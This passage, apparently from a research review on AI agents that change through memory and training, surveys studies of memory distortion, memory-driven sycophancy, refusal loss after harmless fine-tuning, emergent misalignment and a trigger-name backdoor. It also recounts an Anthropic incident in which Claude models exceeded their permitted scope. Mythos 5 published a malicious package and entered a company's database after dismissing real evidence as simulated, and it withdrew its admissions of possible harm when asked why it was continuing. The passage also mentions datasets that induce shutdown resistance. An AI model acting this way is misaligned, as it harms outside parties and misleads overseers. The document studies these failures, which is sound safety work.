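Without this feedback, the average share of unsafe answers to the advice questions was 76% in the first round and 75% in the third. With feedback, it rose from 76% to 86%. On average, therefore, biased praise increased the share of unsafe answers, but the agents' own flawed answers did not. GPT-5 was more sensitive than most, with its share rising from 49% to 78% with feedback and to 59% without it.

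On the advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in the first round 67% of the time with memory and 27% without it. On the tool tasks, however, memory made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, which acted unsafely in 77% of first-round cases with memory and 78% without it. Both rates rose to 89% by the third round, so the later tasks were probably harder. With A-MEM, a more structured memory system that links and updates its notes, the same model acted unsafely less often, in 60% of cases in the first round and 72% by the third. Memory can therefore make an agent safer even when some entries are misleading.

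Adding safety guidelines to the prompt cut the unsafe share of first-round advice from 76% to 56% but helped little on the tool tasks. Xie and colleagues had more success with a tool that let the agent correct its own memories. Gemini's unsafe answers fell from 67% to 19%, although they rose to 30% by the third round if the user's feedback was biased. The agent could also search the web on the advice questions, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up facts. When the agent used A-MEM, however, the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's first-round failures on the tool tasks from 60% to 74%.

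### How repeated summarising distorts a preference

Agents shorten their memories to save space, and each shortening can change the meaning. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a user's taste in food:

1. The user says they like mild spicy food, and the agent stores the remark.
2. A later summary drops the word "mild" and records that the user likes spicy food.
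3. Another rewrite strengthens this to a love of very spicy food.
4. The user asks for a suggestion, and the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

If the agent writes each summary from the last one, it cannot restore a qualification that has already been dropped. Qualifications are easy to lose because a summary that omits "mild" still seems to be about the right subject. The web-shop agent lost one in a single step when it left "this week" out of its note about the orders table. The agent's own behaviour could then seem to confirm the error. If it keeps suggesting hot dishes and the user sometimes orders one, those orders become new evidence for the stronger claim in the next summary.

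Lam and colleagues propose to measure the distortion, δ (delta), after T updates as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K)).

M is the current memory and K is an accurate record. E converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how closely the two lists agree, with 1 for a perfect match. Texts on the same subject tend to score as similar even if they would lead to very different actions.

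They argue that if each update adds at most ε (epsilon) to the distortion, T updates add at most T × ε. If software keeps the original conversations and uses them to correct the memory every N updates, the distortion stays below about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves. With ε at 0.002, the limit after 200 updates is 0.4, but correcting the memory every ten updates lowers it to about 0.02. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and the spicy-food case is an illustration rather than an experiment. In their tests, Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar case of a summary distorting information. One email offered an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offered a colleague £25,000. The memory system combined them into a range for European staff, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000, which neither email mentioned.

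Some memories are already wrong when the agent stores them. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a restaurant that will suit a vegetarian colleague. The agent records that the user is vegetarian, and three weeks later it objects when the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,079 user-labelled possible memories, and users did not want the agent to store 28% of them.

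One method tests a memory before storing it. A model answers three invented future requests with and without the memory: one where it should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it could do harm. Other models then compare the answers. The method agreed with users' decisions about which memories to keep 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 72% from storing everything. Its advantage was larger when accuracy was measured separately for memories to keep and memories to reject and then averaged. By that measure it scored 64%, compared with 50% for storing everything.

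### Memory and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Memory could increase it by giving the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested this with 598 questions in science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant responds. The model later answered the question with either the full conversation in its context or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. For the questions that the model answered correctly with no context, the team counted how often it switched to the answer implied by the user's misconception.

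With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from a memory system instead, it switched on 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep). The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The notes often kept the user's claim but left out the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate for moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Labelling a complete conversation in the context as memories raised the rate for moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%.

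Memory can correct errors in the same way. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes led the model to correct 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral questions. Replacing those notes with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation removed most of the extra sycophancy, lowering the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate recall test. Each summary came directly from the conversation, so this result does not show that rewriting one summary from another is safe. Bensal and colleagues expect their summary method to get worse over time because it has no way to reconcile old and new summaries.

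*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with real people. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

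A short profile of the user, drawn from the conversations, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not significantly change the rate for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. With the full conversations, Llama's rate rose by 25 points, but GPT-5.1's still did not change significantly.

The researchers also tried conversations of the same length that were unrelated to the user. These raised the rate by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The user's real conversations had a similar effect on Gemini (12 points) and GPT-4.1 Mini (4 points), so much of that effect may come from having more text in the context. The profiles had a larger effect, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could account for some of it.

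In a separate test, the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model the conversation history did not increase the match overall, but it did when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

Later benchmarks distinguish other kinds of agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) includes deference to a user's claimed expertise, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will confirm a memory that isn't in its store.

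### Altered values, altered beliefs or lost instructions

Suppose a customer-service agent starts giving refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. The refunds would look the same whatever the cause, but the remedy would depend on it. The agent's values may have changed, so that it now cares more about high ratings than about the shop's money. It may still want what the shop wants but wrongly believe that the shop prefers generous refunds. Or it may be paying less attention to an instruction to check every claim because that instruction is now buried under thousands of lines of notes.

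Four tests can help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows what should happen in the simplest version of each case.

| Test | Altered values | Altered beliefs | Lost attention to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the new text with unrelated text of the same length | Refunds stop | Refunds stop | Refunds continue |
| Repeat the original instructions just before the decision | Refunds continue | Refunds continue | Refunds stop |
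| Show evidence that the shop does not want such refunds | Refunds continue | Refunds stop | Refunds may stop, since the evidence is also a reminder |
| Set new choices between ratings and the shop's money, with all the facts and instructions given | Choices differ from a fresh agent's | Choices match a fresh agent's | Choices match a fresh agent's |

Comparing agents with and without memory shows that memory caused a change, but does not distinguish among the three explanations. Removing a single memory, as Zhang and colleagues do, identifies the text responsible but not how it caused the change.

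Jain and colleagues ran the test with unrelated text, and the result suggests that length alone makes some models more agreeable. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a close version of this test with their file-based agents, keeping the dangerous note the same while only the surrounding material grew. They suggest that the extra text diluted the agent's attention to safety instructions. But they acknowledge that this text, which was about configurations and services, may also have made access to credentials seem routine. Repeating the test with 20,000 tokens about gardening would help to separate the two explanations.

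For the office assistants, a false belief is often the simplest explanation. An agent can give an outdated address or a made-up severance figure without any change in its values. A change in belief could also explain at least part of the sycophancy results. A model that has always tended to go along with users will change its answers when its notes record that the user holds a certain view, and again when they record that the user has changed their mind. That tendency existed before the memory was added, so it would count as a flaw in the tested model rather than as value drift.

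The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests is harder to explain. Its strategies came from repairing software, so they probably did not claim that harmful code is acceptable. They may have distracted the model from its safety training, or encouraged it to treat every request as a problem to solve. The reminder to decide independently restored only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points the agent had lost, but the reminder covered how to use memories and did not repeat any rule about harmful code. Testing the agent with equally long notes on another subject would have been more informative.

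The moral debates in the study by Geng and colleagues come closest to testing values directly, but GPT-5 may have learned a relevant consideration from its opponent, or continued to defend a position because the conversation was still in its context. A better test would give the agent new dilemmas on unrelated subjects, state all the relevant facts, and compare its choices with those of a fresh copy. If the agent consistently gave more weight to one consideration than the fresh copy did, a change in values would be the best explanation.

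These tests can still fail in cases like Herd's, where an agent decides that the "anyone" it must not harm includes other AI agents. Repeating the instruction would not settle what "anyone" means.

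## Experiments that change the weights

A developer can also train new knowledge into a model's weights. Search corrects only the beliefs that an agent checks, as the tests on recent deaths showed, and a note helps only if the agent opens it. Training might also correct beliefs that the agent would not check. But the same weights produce the model's refusals, its honesty and the rest of its behaviour, so training on one subject can change behaviour on another.

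### Why new training disturbs old behaviour

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how catastrophic forgetting happens. An old task needs a + b to equal 2, and a new task needs a to equal 3. Both weights start at 1, so the model does the old task perfectly. The error on the new task depends only on a, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The sum is now 4, and the model fails the old task. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would satisfy both tasks, but training on the new task alone never changes b. Training can find that solution if the developer mixes in examples of the old task, a method called replay.

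A large model has far more room for such solutions, but its training data can have the same gap. A set of company invoices contains no requests for help with a crime, so training on it won't correct an update that happens to weaken refusals. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, and later experiments have repeated the result. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this weakening is a structural property of fine-tuning. It adds that research on forgetting has mostly tried to preserve task performance rather than alignment.

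Developers can limit how much of a model they retrain. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), retraining a whole model overwrites every weight, so any drift can affect all its tasks at once. Large deployed systems that keep learning almost always use narrower updates, either holding some layers fixed or training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. An adapter limits how many weights change, but a small change in the weights can still produce a large change in behaviour.

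### Lost knowledge and lost habits

A model that fails an old task after new training may still have the knowledge it needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, so that old and new facts could not overlap. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

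At each stage, the team also gave a copy of the model a short refresher on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies made early in the new training and to 96% for those made at the end. The refresher did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The model had lost the ability to apply them. Zheng and colleagues traced much of this loss to the network's lower layers. Holding those layers fixed raised accuracy after the new training from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that did not store old data reached at most 22%.

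Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that presented it as a completely obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. They conclude that the model had not really forgotten its safety training, but it could also have learned to refuse again from scratch, since refusing is easy to learn. The test covered only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. A deployed agent that had stopped refusing would have kept complying with harmful requests until somebody noticed.

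### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also give a model traits that its training data never display. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that humans should be subservient to AI. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

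Rao, Gong and colleagues note in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that matched controls did not show the effect. One control used secure code. In another, the code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that slips flaws into a user's program, and this affected its answers elsewhere.

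Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes this work on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In one case, the smallest possible type of adapter was enough to produce the effect. Larger models are susceptible too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on an honesty test fell by less, from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions.

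Some of this unevenness is predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Before any harmful training, they recorded each model's internal activity on 822 ordinary user prompts and on the training data, and measured each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

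This result counts against the popular idea that the model switches to an evil persona, because a complete switch should also affect distant prompts. When Li and colleagues produced a persona through instructions in the prompt, distance made no difference. Reformatting the training data without changing its content, for example by recasting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A developer could use the distance measure to decide which prompts to test most heavily after an update. The measure would predict single answers less well than the correlation suggests, because the team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest relationship.

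Rao and colleagues tested whether good data can reverse emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. In the first experiments, where the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, about 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. A standard test of harmful requests showed no strong signal, because emergent misalignment mostly appears as harmful answers to harmless questions. A developer who checked only refusals after an update could therefore miss it.

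The same dataset can also affect different versions of a model differently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to checkpoints, or saved copies, from different points in pretraining. Some became measurably more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. The fact that an update was harmless to one version is therefore only weak evidence that it will be harmless to the next.

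### Bird names and other harmless data

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues used training data that looked harmless, unlike insecure code or bad medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

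Clarke and colleagues found that they could strengthen the effect in small models by adding modern bird names to the training data. They put one user's name, Michael, on every request that received an archaic answer. Trained only on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave answers with a 19th-century character 8.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. The team then added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names from the same book that are still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. Training on only modern names or only archaic names had almost no effect.

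They suggest that the effect depends on contrast. If every example is archaic, the model can treat old-fashioned answers as part of the bird task. The modern examples rule that out, so the model connects the old-fashioned manner with Michael instead. A company that trained one model on many customers' conversations might create the same contrast by accident, with one customer's unusual material among thousands of ordinary exchanges. A safety test that never mentioned that customer would miss the problem, and a filter that checked each example separately would detect only bird names.

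This kind of shift can also happen without changing the weights. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler in the context of Llama 3.3 70B (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Clearing the context removes the cause of this shift, whereas a change made by training persists across sessions.

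Stories can have a comparable effect on much larger models. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters from elite universities had one trait and other helpful characters had another. The experimenters swapped the two traits between runs to control for one being easier to learn. Kimi-K2.6, acting as an assistant, showed the elite characters' trait in 44.7% of test conversations and the other trait in 13.0%. When the experimenters made each training step five times as large and doubled the number of stories per step, the figures were 26.5% and 23.3%, with no clear difference between them. A developer might therefore see or miss a side effect depending on training settings unrelated to the data's content.

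The problem has also appeared in commercial training. Data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model less honest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). To study many such cases, the researchers built an automated search that found 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, but many of the datasets also produced these behaviours in models of other sizes and from other families.

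Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Careful reading by experts would therefore be a poor safeguard against these side effects, and using a model to screen the data could help considerably. The figures do not show how often ordinary data has side effects, because the search selected for surprising ones.

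### Ways to limit the change

If side effects are hard to foresee, a developer can try to keep the updated model close to the original. One method penalises the model during training whenever its answers to other questions move away from the original's. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty to teach a narrow harmful behaviour without broad misalignment. Broad misalignment is thus avoidable in principle, though ordinary training tends towards it.

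On-policy reinforcement learning is another way to try to limit how much training changes the model. The model writes its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since the model was already somewhat likely to write those answers, it may need to change less than it would to imitate text from another source. In self-distillation, a copy of the model answers questions with the new material in its context. The model then trains to give the same answers without the material, which moves the lesson from the context window into the weights.

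A third approach changes the network's design by adding sparse memory layers, which are large tables of trainable entries. Each input uses only a few of these entries. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) uses such layers so that the network can learn a new fact by changing only a few entries. This is a promising way to separate facts from one another, but it would protect refusals only if they depended on different entries from the new facts, and the bird-name experiment shows that training on a few apparently isolated facts can change a model's behavior well beyond those facts.

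Staying close to the original model also preserves its faults. A contributor to the forum discussion of *a list of research directions in character training* argues that training a well-aligned model on its own writing should preserve the internal processes behind its good behaviour. But if the model is secretly scheming against its developers, the same method might preserve the scheming, and text from a different model would be the better choice. Developers would therefore have to know which kind of model they had before choosing the method. The contributor offers no data, but an experiment on refusals shows a similar trade-off.

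### Safety over a sequence of updates

Most of these experiments train a model once, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B three harmless updates in a row, one each on completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each update used 5,000 examples to train an adapter, which the team merged into the model before starting the next update. They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.

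Every order made both models comply with more harmful requests. Averaged over the six orders, the compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order mattered a great deal. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% after them when they came last. Testing each update separately on a fresh model would therefore have underestimated the damage. Compliance also fell during some training, as in one order where Mistral's rate dropped from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final update.

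Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 safety examples into each update. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They used the examples in two ways, which appear as separate terms in the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L(task) + β × L(safe answers) + α × D(original).

L(task) is the error on the new task. L(safe answers) is the error in reproducing reference answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. D(original) measures how far the model's outputs on the safety examples have moved from those of the original model. Setting β or α to zero removes the corresponding term. Each table cell lists the Mistral figure first and the Llama figure second. The safety figures are averages over three of the six orders, and the code score runs from 0 to 100.

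| Training | Code score | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 9.8 / 7.3 | 52.1% / 5.8% | 13.0% / 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 54.1 / 52.8 | 69.6% / 38.3% | 3.9% / 11.1% |
| With written safe answers | 53.2 / 53.4 | 1.0% / 1.2% | 66.4% / 77.2% |
| With matching to the original | 53.9 / 53.9 | 46.7% / 4.9% | 18.1% / 74.9% |
| With both | 53.6 / 53.7 | 7.1% / 1.4% | 60.5% / 72.3% |

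The models learned to complete code about equally well under every method, so protecting safety barely reduced the new skill they gained. Training on written safe answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked dangerous. Training to match the original model avoided most of those refusals but left Mistral nearly as unsafe as before. For Llama, matching worked well against harmful requests because the original model already refused most of them, but it also preserved Llama's tendency to refuse harmless ones.

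The second row of the table also helps explain the effect of the harmless updates. Llama became more likely to comply with harmful requests and far more likely to comply with harmless ones, which looks more like a general increase in compliance than a change in what the model treats as harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not run Zheng's refresher test, which might have shown whether the old distinctions were still there.

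When the team used equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples in two of the orders, Mistral refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer harmless requests but complied with 1 to 6 points more harmful ones. The team also tracked a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. In Mistral, matching the original left this pattern almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, while training on written answers lowered the similarity to 0.718. Yet the version trained on written answers complied with far fewer harmful requests, so developers cannot rely on this measure instead of testing the model's behavior.

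Newer models may be less affected. In the same test, Gemma-2-9B's harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5% after the three tasks, and it stayed at 2.1% with both protections. But all three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and the tasks came from public datasets rather than customers. The experiment measured refusals of direct requests, so it would not have detected emergent misalignment or a loss of honesty. The results are good evidence that damage from harmless updates can accumulate and that replay can prevent it, but the percentages should not be applied to current commercial systems.

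Two other studies from late 2026 suggest why a sequence of updates behaves differently from a single one. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes part of the problem to fixed refusal texts, which are fragile under further fine-tuning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that one round of training can widen the effects of the next. The researchers first trained a model under its default prompt, then on a different dataset under a special prompt. The second round affected behaviour equally under other prompts. An update that had narrow effects when tested on the original model might therefore have broader effects after several other updates.

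Three updates is also a short sequence. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor retrain their model on user feedback and release a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, the model could go through three updates in a day. The daily character training proposed in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* could fit into such a cycle. Jackson and colleagues test each version for declines in performance before release, but they report no character training, so their work shows only that a company can retrain a model that quickly.

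*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes character training as largely unexplored in published research as of mid-2026, though fine-tuning on personality data does shape a model more robustly than prompting. Daily character training would work much like replay and could overshoot in the same way. Mistral learned to refuse harmless requests from only 500 examples per update, even though 150 of them showed an assistant helping with such requests. A model trained every day to be cautious or warm might become slightly more cautious or flattering with each release, and a test that compared it only with the previous day's version could miss the trend.

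## What has been observed in real systems

Researchers running an experiment choose what a model reads and can repeat the test with one thing changed, whereas a real incident happens once and often has several causes. Anthropic has published a detailed record of a model acting on an out-of-date belief, and later replayed altered versions of parts of the incident to find out which causes mattered. Evidence about systems that change during use is more limited and comes mostly from the companies and people involved.

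### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill in which it has to find text hidden on a practice machine. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look.

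One of the three, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. It did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates on its connections, and it took the system date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The date and the certificates were genuine. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

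This is the same mistake as in the earlier clock example. It is unclear how outdated Mythos 5's knowledge was. If its training cutoff is similar to Claude Fable 5's, January 2026, its training data included the start of the year it treated as suspicious. If the data covered those last months only thinly, the model could still have estimated the current year as 2025.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

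In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It argued that they were otherwise doing what the test asked. It considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (the harness is the software around the model). But it also said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

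Critics replied that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it believes. A model trained to finish tasks might settle on whichever belief permits the next step, and the belief that nothing is real permits almost any step. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic largely accepted this view. It named two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

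The two explanations call for different remedies. A model that is merely out of date needs the correct date and an accurate description of its situation, but one that reasons towards a convenient conclusion may find a reason to dismiss the correct date.

### What the replays showed

Mythos 5's weights did not change during the incident, so a fresh copy was as out of date as the one in the run. Anthropic showed fresh copies the model's tool results one at a time, without the preceding context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read new evidence as a sign of a real system at only three points, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address the question in the other 27%.

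The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies answered a direct question that the model in the run was not asked, although leaving out the 27% raises the 1% only to about 1.5%. More importantly, the model in the run had been told it was in a simulation. Such exercises often include realistic details on purpose, so it had some reason to discount them. A fairer comparison would give the fresh copies the original prompt along with each result. Even so, the 79% shows that the weights held enough knowledge to recognise the real internet of 2026.

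An internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, spent roughly 50,000 tokens of a run openly testing whether its internet was real, and suggested that it might be in a sealed replica with a future date. It read 31% of the evidence from this stretch as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model repeated the error 75% of the time, concluding that it was in a simulation.

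A belief that came directly from fixed weights should also stay much the same throughout a run. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to publishing (around action 70) | up to about 88% |
| From then until about action 170 | about 60% |
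| Action 250 | about 15% |
| From then until the first compaction (around action 870) | about 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including publication (around action 1,400) | near zero |
| After the second compaction (around action 1,690) | about 40%, then about 30% |

Mythos 5 was most open to the possibility of real harm just after it chose its plan, and became less open to it as signs that the internet was real accumulated. Its answers fell after one compaction and rose after the other. A compaction could have strengthened its belief that it was in a simulation if the summary recorded this as a fact, or weakened the belief if the summary dropped the earlier arguments. Two compactions in a single run are too few to confirm this.

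The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in response to ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. By the arithmetic of the clock example, a 5% chance is too high to justify going ahead if the possible harm is 100 times the benefit.

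The clearest evidence against the July explanation comes from replays in which Anthropic changed what the model saw. When Anthropic added extra signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In replays from an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, it acted outside the exercise in about 74% to 89% of cases, whatever the evidence suggested. If the false belief had been causing the actions, weakening it this much should have reduced them.

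The belief did affect Mythos 5's behaviour when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic added a line stating that the connection led to a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Without that line, it had good reason to suspect the truth but did not stop. A careful person would have stopped at the suspicion, so confusion alone does not explain the behaviour.

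A reminder that didn't mention dates or simulations also worked. Anthropic inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task. The model never stopped without the message. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, in 55% when there was one turn in between, in 45% with two turns, and in 40% with three. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides an instruction. This resembles the way models can attend less to instructions as their context grows, but here much of the decline occurred within three turns.

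Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 19% of these the translation indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent content, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### How much staleness explains

Other models made similar errors without mistaking the date. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked, it said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged the company's systems, from 69% of replays to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted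 reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which never described its environment as simulated but assumed other people's machines were part of the exercise. Both Opus models were mistaken about permission or scope, and newer training data would not have corrected them. Unauthorised actions also do not seem to require a false instruction about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

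Comparing versions of a model that were trained differently can also help separate the effects of reasoning from those of knowledge. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 that branched from the same point partway through reinforcement learning. One received more training on tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where it is rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The versions shared their pretraining, so newer knowledge of the world probably doesn't explain the difference.

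Later models also behaved better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. However, the calendar argument from the original run also appeared in one of Anthropic's related tests, where a model dismissed a stated date in August 2026 on the grounds that the real year was 2025.

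Fixed weights may also have contributed by preserving an assumption learned in training. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on fake websites or applications by reasoning, correctly, that these were not real. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That assumption would become a stale belief once a model was used on real systems. A later training cutoff would not remove it, since each new model would learn it again from the same kind of training.

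Mythos 5's outdated sense of the date explains one of the arguments it used, but not why it accepted a bad argument so readily. The same weights judged the evidence better in a fresh context, and the model often kept going even when it acknowledged that its target might be real. Anthropic could test the date's role more directly by replaying the run with the clock set to a year the model expects, or with an added sentence explaining that people use models long after their training data ends. If the model then found another reason to call the internet simulated, that would suggest the date had been an excuse.

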